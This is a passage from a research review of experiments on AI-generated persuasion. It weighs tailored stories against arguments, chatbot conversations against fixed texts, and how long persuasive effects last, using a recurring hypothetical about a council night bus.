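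Feelings may not lead to action either. In *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026) had 658 White Americans talk with an AI about Latine immigrants or an unrelated topic. The conversations led people to distinguish less sharply between "us" and "them", but their behavior didn't match this change.

The quality of the script is a better explanation. In the *Science* experiments, deep canvassing meant asking for the person's views and then arguing, without a focus on stories, so Futurism's description fits the doorstep method better than the chatbots' instructions. A chatbot that spends half of a seven-turn conversation asking questions also has less time to make its case. If stories are what persuade people, the chatbots listened without getting to the persuasive part.

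The storytelling instruction did no better than the basic one, but it did not include asking about the person's experience first. Nobody has compared a full deep canvassing script, with both the question and the story, against a chatbot that only argues. Such a script might do better than either instruction alone, but this is a guess based on the doorstep experiments.

It is also possible that the stories in the immigration conversations had no special effect, and that the people who heard them were easier to persuade. In that case, a persuasive conversation would have worked in both sets of experiments with or without stories, and the randomized evidence for stories would come only from human canvassers, whose arguments alone had no detectable effect. Chatbots' arguments often do persuade, so adding a story may help them less.

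Researchers could test this by having the AI ask everyone about their experience and then randomly give them either a story or facts of the same length. The whole conversation reduced prejudice by about 3 points, so the advantage of a story over facts is probably smaller. Detecting a 1.5-point advantage would require about 4,400 people in each group, four times as many as Costello and colleagues had in total. Adjusting for earlier attitudes would reduce that number somewhat.

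## Does tailoring a story to the reader make it more persuasive?

Readers generally give a story higher ratings when it fits their own lives, and they may feel more empathy for the person telling it. It is much less clear whether such a story changes more minds. Two studies have compared tailored stories with fixed ones and measured policy attitudes. One found no benefit from tailoring, and the other found benefits that may have had another cause. For arguments, the largest experiments found that tailoring added less than half a point on a 100-point scale.

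### Three ways to tailor a story

A writer can match the main character to the reader, as Meera's story does for Priya.

Another way to tailor a story is to match it to an experience the reader has described. If Priya tells a chatbot about the night she waited an hour for a taxi while her son was ill at home, the chatbot can write about someone who had a similar night.

A writer can also fit the appeal to the reader's personality or politics. For a reader who worries about local businesses, the story might follow Dan's employer as she loses her best cook. For a trade unionist, it might focus on Dan's lost wages.

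A story can be tailored in one of these ways without the others. Priya might find a story about a nurse unconvincing because it appeals to values she doesn't share, while a story about a retired miner might describe exactly what she went through. Researchers have mostly tested the first two kinds of tailoring with stories and the third with arguments and advertisements, so the results are hard to compare.

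### Putting the reader in the story

*MirrorStories* (Yunusov, Sidat and Emami, 2024) had 26 students each read three short stories with a moral, such as "Kindness is never wasted". One was a fable by Aesop, one was a generic AI story, and one was an AI story whose main character shared the student's name, age, gender, ethnicity and interests. The students rated the tailored stories 4.22 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.37 for the generic ones.

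One of the four ratings was how personal the story felt, so the tailored stories were almost bound to score higher on that rating. The students could nearly always identify the moral, whichever version they read, so tailoring did not obscure the message. But the researchers didn't ask whether students agreed more with the moral after reading about a character like themselves.

Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, did measure attitudes. They asked US parents to read about two versions of the year 2050, one with strong climate policies and one without. Some parents read a factual report. Others read letters GPT-4 had written as either a stranger living in 2050 or the parent's own child as an adult. Parents who got letters from their child first gave the child's name, age, gender and location for GPT-4 to use.

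Neither letter made parents more supportive of climate policy than the report did. On a 7-point scale, support was 0.01 points lower after the stranger's letter and 0.05 lower after the child's. Parents could also donate a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The share who did was 3 and 4 percentage points higher after the letters, but neither difference was statistically significant. The two letters did not differ significantly on either measure.

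Tailoring could still have a small benefit. On a 100-point scale, the interval for the difference in policy support runs from about 4 points in favour of the stranger's letter to 2.5 points in favour of the child's.

As planned, the researchers analysed only the parents who had opened both versions of the future. This left 659 parents who read the report, 515 who read the stranger's letters and 480 who read the child's. If the groups were about equal in size at the start, more parents gave up on the letters than on the report. Those who kept reading the letters may have cared more about the climate, but that would make the letters look more persuasive than they were, so it is unlikely to explain the lack of an effect.

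Both letters increased parents' empathy for people living in 2050 by similar amounts, and parents with more empathy tended to support climate policy more. The letters also made the better future seem less likely, which may have cancelled out any effect of the added empathy on policy support. The researchers had not planned that analysis, so this explanation is tentative. Still, the experiment shows that a story can increase empathy without changing support for a policy, so studies that measured only empathy can't establish that a story changed policy support.

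### Answering the reader's own experience

One of those studies, *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency*, includes four experiments with 985 people in total. Participants wrote about an experience of their own, then read one story by a person and one by ChatGPT. A program chose the human story by searching a collection of 1,568 for a narrator the participant would empathize with.

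In two of the experiments, the program chose ChatGPT's story in the same way, from a set ChatGPT had written in response to other people's experiences. In the other two, ChatGPT wrote a new story in response to the participant's own experience. The table gives the average empathy scores.

| ChatGPT's story | Authors disclosed? | Empathy for ChatGPT's story | Empathy for the human story |
|---|---|---|---|
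| Chosen from the existing set | No | 3.83 | 4.01 |
| Chosen from the existing set | Yes | 3.61 | 4.10 |
| Written for the participant | No | 4.30 | 3.96 |
| Written for the participant | Yes | 4.02 | 3.93 |

When participants did not know who had written the stories, they felt less empathy for ChatGPT's existing stories than for human-written ones (d = 0.24), but more empathy for stories ChatGPT had tailored to them than for the human-written ones (d = 0.47). When they knew who had written the stories, they no longer felt significantly more empathy for the tailored stories than for the human-written ones.

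But tailoring still helped when readers were told who wrote the stories. ChatGPT's tailored stories then scored 0.41 points higher than its existing ones, compared with 0.47 points higher when the authors were hidden. Disclosure reduced empathy for both kinds of AI story, which brought the tailored ones down to the level of the human stories.

This comparison is informative because ChatGPT wrote both sets of stories in response to someone's experience, and the main difference was whether that person was the reader. The existing stories were already a fairly good match, so the benefit came from an even closer fit. The comparison is weaker because the two kinds of AI story came from separate experiments, and the researchers did not randomly assign people between them.

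In *Perfectly to a Tee*, Bhattacharjee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured a change in belief, though in people's thoughts about themselves rather than about a public issue. They recruited 174 crowdworkers and 172 students, all aged 18 to 25. Each participant chose a negative thought they often had, such as that they were achieving less than others, rated how strongly they believed it from 1 to 7, and described their situation. Participants then read either a human-written story about someone with the same kind of thought or a version of that story that GPT-4 had rewritten to fit their description.

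Among crowdworkers, belief in the negative thought fell by 0.64 points after the tailored story and 0.26 after the human-written one. Among students, it fell by 0.65 and 0.49 points, and the difference was not significant. Averaged across the two groups, the tailored stories reduced belief by about 0.27 points more (interval 0.04 to 0.51), or 4.6 points on a 100-point scale.

Readers also found the tailored stories more relatable. But GPT-4 may have improved the stories in ways unrelated to the reader, for instance by stating the lesson more clearly. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed a third group who read GPT-4's rewrites without personal details.

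### Writing your own future with an AI

The largest effects come from stories that people wrote about their own lives with an AI's help. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that asks people about their circumstances, then writes the opening of a story in which a policy problem disrupts their lives. They continue the story for six or seven minutes, and the AI suggests the next few words whenever they pause.

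In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, one group wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the second, with 894, one group wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. In each experiment, a comparison group read an expert's fixed story about the same issue, and another wrote with the AI about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

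| Effect of the tailored story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Issue feels relevant to own life, compared with fixed story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Issue feels relevant to own life, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with fixed story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

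The tailored stories made both issues feel closer to people's own lives, but they clearly changed policy attitudes only on satellite security. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people already had firmer opinions on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage over the previous two years. In the science experiment, the effect on attitudes was also concentrated among people who knew little about the subject.

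The effect of 0.54 is large, but it depends partly on how persuasive the fixed story was. Subtracting the figures in the table suggests that the fixed satellite story moved attitudes only about 0.13 standard deviations more than unrelated writing did. The fixed science story did no better than unrelated writing. Human-written stories have typically moved attitudes by about 0.28 to 0.39 standard deviations compared with no message. If the fixed satellite story had been that persuasive, the tailored version's advantage would have been between 0.28 and 0.39.

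Part of the remaining advantage may come from writing about satellites rather than from tailoring. The people who read the fixed story wrote nothing, and those who wrote about a celebrity didn't spend seven minutes thinking about satellites. To isolate the effect of tailoring, a study would need a group that writes a story with the AI about a satellite attack on a stranger.

The attitude questions may also have favoured the tailored story. In the science experiment, one of the two questions asked how much US science had benefited the participant personally, and a story about the participant's own medical care could change that answer without changing their view of the budget. This objection applies less to the satellite questions, because the tailored story raised support for spending by 0.51 standard deviations compared with the fixed story.

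A personal story can also distract people from the policy. In the science experiment, about 13% of the substantive complaints were about this. One participant had been thinking more about science funding in their own life than in general. Similarly, Priya might finish Meera's story thinking about her own trip home on Friday instead of what the council should do.

These are the main results so far. Only the last three studies in the table measured beliefs, attitudes or actions.

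| Study | Tailored text compared with | Ratings or feelings | Beliefs, attitudes or actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yunusov and colleagues | Generic stories | Higher ratings | Not measured |
| *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency* | ChatGPT stories written for other people | More empathy | Not measured |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Human-written stories | More relatable | Negative belief fell more, significantly in one group of two |
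| Powdthavee and colleagues | Letter from a stranger | Similar empathy | No significant difference |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Fixed stories by experts | Issue felt more relevant | Small effect on one issue, large on the other |

### When readers notice the tailoring

A story can fit its reader too closely. Some young adults in research by Bhattacharjee and colleagues doubted that a stranger had been through exactly what they had just described, and concluded that a program had turned their answers into a story. One participant said a slightly different situation might have offered a fresh view of the problem.

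Errors can be just as distracting. A participant in research by Ashkinaze and colleagues complained that the AI had suggested a phone call to an aunt who had died. Readers can check every invented detail in a story that claims to be about them, which they can't do when the story is about a generic character.

Noticing the tailoring could remind readers that somebody is trying to influence them, and so undo the absorption that is supposed to make stories persuasive. Experiments may exaggerate this problem, because participants have usually typed in their details a few minutes before reading them in the story. A company that already had the data would not need to ask for it first, although readers who noticed the tailoring might object more strongly.

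Keeping the reader's problem but changing the wording can make tailoring less obvious. The system in *When a Story Feels Like Mine* (2026) writes stories about health habits for older adults. It identifies what is holding a person back, chooses a strategy to help, and writes about a peer who uses that strategy. It is instructed not to repeat the person's exact words.

### Tailored arguments and appeals

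There is more evidence on arguments, and the benefits are mostly small. In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalizing what the chatbot wrote:

- adding the person's starting opinion and reasons to its instructions
- training it on conversations that included this information and nine details such as age and political party
- training the program that chose between its draft replies to use the same information.

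On average, personalization added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points, and no personalization method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. Instructing the AI to use facts and evidence added more than five times as much as personalization did on average.

But the chatbots could respond to what people wrote during the conversation even without this information. The 0.43 points therefore measure only the benefit of having the information in advance, and the total benefit of adapting to a person may be larger.

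Personal information seemed to matter more in the live debates that Salvi and colleagues ran. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that when GPT-4 had information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human debater in roughly two-thirds of trials. That figure compares an AI with people, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 would have had without the information. *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) adds that GPT-4 without the information also did better than the human debaters, but not significantly.

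Two earlier papers on written messages had conflicting results. Matz and colleagues (2024) found across four studies that ChatGPT's messages were more persuasive when they matched the recipient's psychological profile, but Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found GPT-4's messages equally persuasive with and without tailoring.

The two studies' results may differ partly because they measured different things. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) lists the first among studies in which people rated tailored messages as more persuasive, and such ratings don't always match changes in attitude. Personality may also be a better basis for tailoring than age or party, in which case both results could be right. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found only modest gains over a good generic message, which is closer to the second study's result.

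Caffier and colleagues measured behaviour as well as ratings. Each participant read six short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities and could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. People wrote half of the posts, and GPT-4.5 wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a person with the opposite characteristics. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post tailored to a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

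In the first experiment, with 658 participants, correctly tailored posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones, and falsely tailored posts raised less. In the second, with 642 participants, correct tailoring increased donations. Correctly tailored posts received an average of 13.7% of the 10-cent bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for falsely tailored ones. The gain over generic posts was about a quarter of a cent per post, and some of it may have come from other charities instead of from people giving more overall, because all six charities competed for the same 10 cents.

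False tailoring reduced the persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's posts more than that of posts written by people. In the second experiment, participants rated GPT-4.5's falsely tailored posts at 4.55 out of 7 for persuasiveness and its generic posts at 4.94. Ratings of falsely tailored and generic human posts did not differ significantly. One possible reason is that GPT-4.5 followed the tailoring instruction more closely than people did, so its posts sounded more obviously meant for someone else.

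### Why the gains are often small

Tailoring can help only if different people respond best to different messages. Suppose the council has two stories about the night bus, one about a shift worker and one about a pensioner visiting his wife in hospital. It can send them to Priya and to Colin, who is retired. The table shows how many points each story would move each of them.

| Reader | Shift worker's story | Pensioner's story |
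|---|---|---|
| Priya | 8 | 4 |
| Colin | 4 | 8 |

If both readers read the same story, the average shift is 6 points, whichever story it is. If each reads the story that persuades them more, the average is 8 points, so tailoring adds 2 points.

Now suppose the shift worker's story moves Colin 6 points and the pensioner's story moves him 7. Sending everyone the shift worker's story would move people 7 points on average, and tailoring would move them 7.5. Tailoring then adds only half a point, which is close to the actual gain in the *Science* experiments.

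If the pensioner's story moved Colin only 2 points, the shift worker's story would be best for both readers, and tailoring would add nothing. Priya would still be easier to persuade than Colin, but that wouldn't help the council choose between the stories.

In the second case, an incorrect match loses more than a correct one gains. Sending each reader the wrong story gives an average of 5 points, 2 below the average for sending everyone the shift worker's story, while a correct match gains only half a point. The council would therefore have to choose correctly more than 80% of the time to do better than sending everyone the shift worker's story.

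Even with the right information, an AI may still match its message poorly to the reader. For example, Crabtree and colleagues told GPT-4o to match people's main moral values in the conversations about transgender rights, but it often failed to do so.

The choice of generic message can make tailoring look better than it is. In the second case, a researcher who used the pensioner's story as the generic message would find an average shift of 5.5 points and report that tailoring added 2 points instead of half a point. Ashkinaze and colleagues' fixed stories may have had this effect, because they persuaded so little. A fairer comparison is with the single message that works best across everyone. Timm and colleagues report that Tappin and colleagues found targeting people by a few demographic details to be 70% more effective than such a message. So large gains are possible, at least when the sender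 can find out in advance which messages work for which groups.

A language model can also write a new story for each reader, which in effect adds columns to the table. But a new story may persuade its reader more because it is a better story, whether or not the tailoring helped. If Meera's story persuades Priya more than Dan's does, the council can find out why by giving Meera's story to Colin. If it also persuades him more than Dan's does, the council should send it to everyone. Caffier and colleagues could check for this because they included posts written for someone other than the reader. Most studies of tailored stories don't include this comparison.

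### Do stories leave more room for tailoring than arguments?

A writer can change more parts of a story than of a fact. The night bus costs every household £6 a year no matter who is reading, but a story about it can have a different main character, setting and ending for each reader. This might matter because readers' own memories can reinforce a story, as Green and Appel describe, and people's memories differ widely. The most persuasive story might therefore vary more from person to person than the most persuasive fact.

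On the other hand, readers often care about characters who are nothing like them. Priya doesn't have to be a cook to want the bus to wait for Dan. In the deep canvassing experiments, stories reduced prejudice even though most listeners did not belong to the group the stories were about. If people take up a stranger's point of view that easily, changing the stranger's job or hometown to match the reader's may add little.

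No large trial appears to have tested this directly. A direct test would need a generic and a tailored version of both a story and an argument, all on the same issue. Powdthavee and colleagues used a generic story, a tailored story and a generic report, but no report tailored to the parent's child. Ashkinaze and colleagues did not include an argument.

The existing data from the *Science* experiments could provide a first estimate. About one in eight conversations used the storytelling instruction, so the researchers could compare how much personalization helped in those conversations with how much it helped in the ones that used facts. The difference would have a margin of error of roughly 0.8 points, which is small enough to detect a large advantage for tailored stories but not a small one. The estimate would also apply only to stories told in a chat, where even the unpersonalized chatbot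 can adapt to what people write.

Arguments may benefit more from tailoring than stories do, because they can answer a person's specific objection. If Priya opposes the night bus because of its cost, a tailored argument can explain that her household would pay £6 a year. A tailored story can give Meera the same job as Priya and a son of the same age, but Priya will still have her reason to oppose the bus unless the plot also deals with the cost.

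## Does taking part in a conversation or an interactive story persuade more than reading?

In the largest experiments, talking with an AI changed attitudes about 3 points more, on a 100-point scale, than reading a short message the AI had written. Two smaller studies found no clear difference, probably in part because their written texts made much the same arguments as the conversations. There is far less evidence on interactive stories. In the most relevant test, a story game persuaded people no better than an essay, but only 15 people played it.

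### An essay, a chatbot and a game

Alavi and colleagues gave all participants the same five arguments for either recycling or public transport, each with a supporting fact. Everyone in the transport groups, for example, read that a commuter can save more than $10,000 a year by not driving. Fourteen people read an essay by GPT-4.1, fourteen talked with a chatbot, and fifteen played a story game like the one about Alex and the mayor. Participants could not finish the chat or the game until all five facts had come up.

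The game used about 1,890 words per player to deliver those facts, or 380 per fact, while the chatbot used about 530, or 110 per fact. Players typed only 41 words on average, because they usually picked one of the moves on offer. People who talked with the chatbot typed about 150.

| Outcome | Essay | Chatbot | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the topic had become more important to them | 29% | 79% | 14% |
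| Said they believed more strongly that the behaviour helps | 57% | 69% | 36% |
| Said they were more likely to act | 29% | 29% | 21% |
| Average rating of how convincing the arguments were (out of 5) | 3.92 | 4.08 | 3.38 |
| Average rating of how much they had learned (out of 5) | 4.07 | 4.29 | 3.30 |
| Average quiz score a day later (out of 5) | 2.07 | 2.93 | 2.60 |

The only clear result on persuasion is that the chatbot made the topic seem more important than either the essay or the game did. The game's 14% and the essay's 29% are about two and four people, so the study can't show that the game was less persuasive than the essay, and it gives no sign that the game was more persuasive. All three measures of change are self-reported, and most participants already recycled or used public transport often, which left little room for change. Every participant received a message, so the study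 also can't show how persuasive any format was compared with no message.

On the quiz that tested learning, people who played the game answered an average of about half a question more correctly than people who read the essay. The researchers highlight this difference in their abstract, but none of the differences in quiz scores was statistically significant.

The study also didn't test a fixed story. The essay was a fixed argument, the chatbot an interactive argument and the game an interactive story. Comparing the game with a fixed story would have shown whether interactivity made the story more or less persuasive. Comparing it with the essay can't show this because the two differ in both form and interactivity. The chatbot and the game were both interactive, so comparing them is a cleaner test of argument against story, and the argument did better. This fits the *Science* experiments,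 in which chatbots persuaded more with facts than with stories.

### Conversation against a fixed text

Hackenburg and colleagues tested fixed messages in two of the three *Science* experiments. Some participants read a 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 instead of talking with a chatbot. The GPT-4o message moved attitudes by 6.1 points compared with the control group, and conversation with GPT-4o moved them by 2.94 points more. The GPT-4.5 message moved them by 6.9 points, and conversation added 3.60. Conversation was therefore about one and a half times as persuasive as the message for both models. (The researchers put GPT-4o's advantage at 41%, but 2.94 is 48% of 6.1.)

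Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, expected conversation to win too. In May 2024 they ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another with 1,819 on whether teachers should bring their political views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing opinion in one of four ways:

- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the person's background and views
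- a six-turn conversation in which it argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change their minds.

The persuasive messages and conversations generally moved people 2.5 to 4 points further towards GPT-4's position than the control messages and conversations about board games did. The generic message was about as persuasive as the tailored one and the conversation in which GPT-4 argued. The motivational interview was often the least persuasive, and it had no significant effect on views about immigration.

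GPT-4 also knew people's backgrounds in both kinds of conversation, so the conversations differed from the generic message in both format and the information GPT-4 had. The tailored message is a better comparison because GPT-4 had the same information when it wrote it, and the conversations were no more persuasive than that message.

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, aimed instead to move people towards the middle. In an experiment on whether the US should admit fewer immigrants, 287 people talked with GPT-4o, which had a list of arguments to draw on, and 277 read the list. Both groups moved towards the midpoint of a 7-point scale. The readers moved further, but the difference was not significant.

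This experiment had no untreated group either, and it left out everyone who began at the midpoint. Some people who happened to give an unusually strong answer at first would have given a milder one later even without any message. That could exaggerate the shift in both groups, but it shouldn't favour one over the other.

| Study | Fixed text | Conversation | Advantage of conversation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
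| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o | 200-word message | Seven turns and nine minutes on average across the experiments | 2.94 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4.5 | 200-word message | As above | 3.60 |
| Argyle and colleagues | Single message, generic or tailored | Six turns, lasting a few minutes at most | No significant difference |
| Walter | List of arguments | Chatbot with the same list | No significant difference |

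### Why do the results differ?

Sample size explains only part of the disagreement. Argyle and colleagues had about 310 people in each condition of each experiment and estimate that they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points, so they should have noticed a 3-point advantage for conversation. But everything GPT-4 wrote was less persuasive in their experiments than in the *Science* ones, perhaps because both issues were so divisive and everyone heard the case against their own opinion. If conversation was still one and a half times as persuasive as a message, its advantage would have been only about 1.2 to 2 points, and they could have missed it at the lower end of that range.

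Walter's comparison had fewer than 300 people in each group, which gives it a margin of error of roughly 3 points. Conversation could still have a modest advantage, although the estimate favors reading. In one analysis, people who had talked with the chatbot ended up about 2 points further from the middle than readers did. That analysis adjusted for how much people felt they had learned, which could have depended on the format, so the exact figure is hard to interpret.

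The fixed texts also differed in how much they contained. A 200-word message takes about a minute to read, while the conversations in the *Science* experiments averaged nine minutes, which gave the chatbot time to add more facts. In Walter's experiment, the chatbot used a median of four arguments from the list, while readers could see the whole list. Argyle and colleagues had an AI summarise the main argument of each message and conversation in one sentence, and the summaries were much the same for all four approaches.

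These differences suggest that conversation persuades more partly because it has room for more information. The *Science* data allow a rough check on how much this explains. In the third experiment, chatbots made an average of about nine fact-checkable claims per conversation, and each extra claim went with about 0.30 points of extra persuasion. If the fixed message had contained no facts at all, the conversation's facts would account for at most

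9.3 claims × 0.30 points = 2.8 points

of GPT-4.5's 3.60-point advantage. A real 200-word message surely contains some facts, so the true share is probably smaller. The rest could come from the chatbot answering people's objections, or simply from people spending longer on the issue. This is only a rough estimate, because the researchers didn't randomize the number of claims and the average of nine covers several models.

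Getting people to talk doesn't seem to persuade them much unless they also hear something new. Argyle and colleagues told GPT-4 not to introduce new arguments in its motivational interviews, which were often the least persuasive approach even though they drew people into the discussion. Deep canvassing, which also spends time on questions, was the least persuasive strategy in the *Science* experiments.

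Enjoying a conversation may not do much to persuade people. Walter's participants enjoyed talking with the chatbot more than reading the list and felt that it addressed their concerns better, but it changed their opinions no more than the list did. People who felt they had learned more, or who trusted the source more, tended to change their opinions more. Once Walter accounted for learning and trust, enjoyment no longer predicted change. These are correlations, but they give reason not to assume that an enjoyable story game will be persuasive.

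Walter also found that people changed their views less when the chatbot made more arguments. Stubborn participants may have prompted the chatbot to argue more, so this doesn't show that the extra arguments made it less persuasive.

In a 2026 experiment, AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers. Both the AI and the canvassers held conversations, so this result doesn't help settle whether conversation persuades more than reading. It also doesn't show whether the AI's stories or its arguments changed people's minds.

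### A chatbot against a teacher's story

A fixed story can match a conversation if it is good enough. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that recruited 5,198 people and tested views on letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees for state residents. Some participants talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher explained why he supported the policy. He had taught undocumented students who excelled at school but couldn't afford college because of their immigration status. A placebo group watched an unrelated video.

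Compared with the placebo, the chatbot increased support by 0.363 points on a five-point scale and the teacher by 0.349, or about 9.1 and 8.7 points on a 100-point scale. The difference between them on the 100-point scale is about 0.4 points, with an interval from roughly 1 point in the teacher's favour to 1.7 in the chatbot's, so neither can have had a large advantage.

This was a strong test for the chatbot, because the researchers chose the video for its large effect in earlier research. They also tried to make the chatbot as persuasive as possible by basing its instructions on training materials for human canvassers. But the conversations were short. The chatbot wrote a median of 258 words, fewer than a teacher talking at an ordinary pace would say in three minutes.

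The result shows that a personal story on video can persuade people about as much as a conversation with a chatbot, even though viewers can't reply to it. It doesn't show that the same account would work as well in print or from an AI. Viewers could see and hear a real person who had been through the events he described, which probably matters.

In a second experiment, with 5,267 people and three issues, Chen and colleagues replaced the teacher with real campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds. The advertisements did slightly better than a newer Claude model on the five-point scale, by about 1.5 points out of 100, but the share of people who supported the advertised position did not detectably differ.

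### What choices do to a story

An interactive story could be more persuasive than a fixed one because it gives readers agency, the sense that their choices affect what happens. When Priya reads about Dan missing the bus, she can't change what he does, but in an interactive version she decides whether to run, and missing the bus can result from her own choice. This might strengthen her identification with the character, since she has to adopt the character's goal to choose a move. Addressing her as "you" might also help, if first-person pronouns are what made the students' stories more absorbing than ChatGPT's.

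Some games also have the player persuade others. In the transport game by Alavi and colleagues, the player can help a volunteer plan a clean-air event and tell the crowd how much public transport cuts emissions. Arguing for a view can affect the person who argues for it. In Walter's experiment, some participants could earn a dollar by moving another person towards the midpoint, and these persuaders moved about 2 points towards it themselves. But the experiment had no comparison group for them, so part of that shift may be the drift towards milder answers that affects everyone who starts away from the midpoint.

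Having to make choices can also interrupt a person's absorption in a story. Alavi and colleagues' players had to respond about 14 times, after an average of 131 words of story. A reader absorbed in Dan's walk home doesn't have to stop and compare three options. Players found the game harder to follow than the essay, with an average rating of 4.20 out of 5 compared with 4.64. The researchers suggest that the story, the role-playing or the amount of text may have demanded more effort.

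The reader may also choose a path that undermines the message. Suppose the reader has Priya ring her sister instead of running for the night bus. The sister arrives in ten minutes, and Priya gets home dry and keeps her job without needing the bus.

A writer can avoid this by making every choice end badly. For example, the sister's phone is off, and there are no taxis at the rank. But if Priya notices that her choices make no difference, she loses the sense of agency that was supposed to make the story persuasive, and she may start to feel that the writer is arguing with her. A fixed story doesn't have this problem because its author chooses the events once and readers don't see the alternatives.

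Players in Alavi and colleagues' study had a similar complaint. Seven of them raised concerns about realism, compared with four chatbot users and none of the essay readers. One player thought it unrealistic that the results of each choice were "positive and smooth". If every choice turns out well, players have little reason to think the same choices would work in a real city. Players' trust in the information averaged 3.27 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for the essay and 3.64 for the chatbot. With so few participants, these differences are too small to be reliable, but they are consistent with the complaints.

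Games written by people show that an interactive story doesn't have to fail in this way. Alavi and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Nussbaum and colleagues in which people who played a game about falling water levels still knew slightly more 11 days later than people who used a static website. Angel and colleagues set a game's story in a virtual version of a real city, and players became more concerned about the climate. This is closer to persuasion than the water study, which is evidence about learning, but the increase in concern doesn't show that reading the same story would have had less effect.

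Alavi and colleagues recommend real settings, credible sources and questions that connect the story to the player's own life. The story-writing system by Ashkinaze and colleagues already connects the story to the participant's life, but their experiments can't separate the effect of this personal link from the effect of taking part.

To help isolate the effect of making choices, an experiment could have one person play the game and a second read the transcript as an ordinary story. Both would read the same words, so if players changed their minds more than readers did, taking part would be the likely reason. Some of the benefit could still come from personalization, since players would steer the story towards what interested them and readers would get somebody else's choices. To detect a 3-point difference reliably, the experiment would need more than 70 times as many players as Alavi and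 colleagues had.

### Will people take part?

Participants in an experiment talk with the chatbot because that is their task, but a campaign has to find people who are willing to. Chen and colleagues spent about $200 on advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat, and got 55 conversations in which the person wrote anything. They then offered a dollar for taking part. Of the 8,253 people who saw that offer, 73 (fewer than 1%) wrote at least two messages.

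The researchers estimate that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 for each person persuaded, compared with $100 for video advertisements. This makes the chatbot look cheaper, but the estimate depends heavily on what happens outside the experiment. They assumed that a conversation would be just as persuasive there, while a video would keep only 1% of its effect. That was the lowest figure any of the 12 experts they surveyed gave. The median was 14%. With a 5-point effect in the experiment and a cost of five cents per view, the median gives

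$0.05 / (0.05 × 0.14) ≈ $7

for each person persuaded by video. On that assumption, the video would be much cheaper than the chatbot. The video is also easier to show to millions of people, since they don't have to agree to a conversation first.

Hackenburg and colleagues raise the same doubt about their own results. Their participants could have stopped after two turns and still been paid, yet they continued for an average of seven. But these people had signed up for a survey, and others may have little interest in a long political discussion with an AI. If a conversation is one and a half times as persuasive as a text, it must reach at least two-thirds as many people to change opinion as much overall.

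In the only test here of a game against an essay, players enjoyed the game about as much as readers enjoyed the essay (3.53 versus 3.50 out of 5) and were slightly less willing to recommend the experience to others. This gives little support to the idea that an interactive story might find an audience more easily than a political chatbot because many people play games for fun. However, the game was plain text and its players were there for a study, so a commercial game with the same message might attract far more people.

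## Do the effects of stories last longer than the effects of arguments?

The effects of stories probably last longer than those of arguments, but the evidence is thin and comes mostly from texts written by people. In one set of experiments, statistics lost most of their influence on beliefs within a day, while stories kept most of theirs. Across 14 studies, stories were still slightly more persuasive than other messages weeks or months later. Researchers have followed up several AI experiments, but those follow-ups did not compare stories with arguments.

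Most AI experiments measure attitudes within minutes of the message, so they can miss differences in how long the effects last. If the council votes on the night bus next month, its members will care what Priya thinks then. Suppose an argument would move her 10 points and a story would move her 8, and that a month later she would keep a third of the argument's effect or half of the story's. The argument would be 2 points ahead on the day, but by the vote the story would be ahead by 4 points to 3.3.

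### One day later

In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) measured how quickly statistics and stories lose their influence on beliefs. They told online participants that hypothetical products had reviews, and asked them to guess whether a randomly chosen review was positive. Before guessing, participants received a statistic, a story about an individual case, or no information. Over a day, the effect of statistics on beliefs fell by 73%, and the effect of stories fell by 32%.

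At these rates, a story can have a much smaller effect than a statistic at first and a larger one the next day. If a statistic moves beliefs by 10 points and a story by 6, then 2.7 and 4.1 points remain the next day. A story needs only about 40% of the statistic's initial effect to match it by then. Stories may have overtaken statistics this way in the study by Graeber and colleagues, since statistics had the stronger effect at first, according to a library database's summary of the article.

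The researchers attribute the difference to memory, because stories came to mind more easily than statistics. Priya may remember Dan running for the bus long after she has forgotten what share of workers finish late.

The experiments give good reason to expect the effects of arguments built on numbers to fade quickly, but the 73% may not apply to arguments in general, which contain more than statistics. Priya could forget the £6 and still remember that the night bus was cheap, which may be all she needs to keep supporting it. Also, the products in the experiments didn't exist, so people had no earlier opinion of them, whereas someone with a settled view of council spending might return to it whichever text she had read.

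### A story whose effect grew

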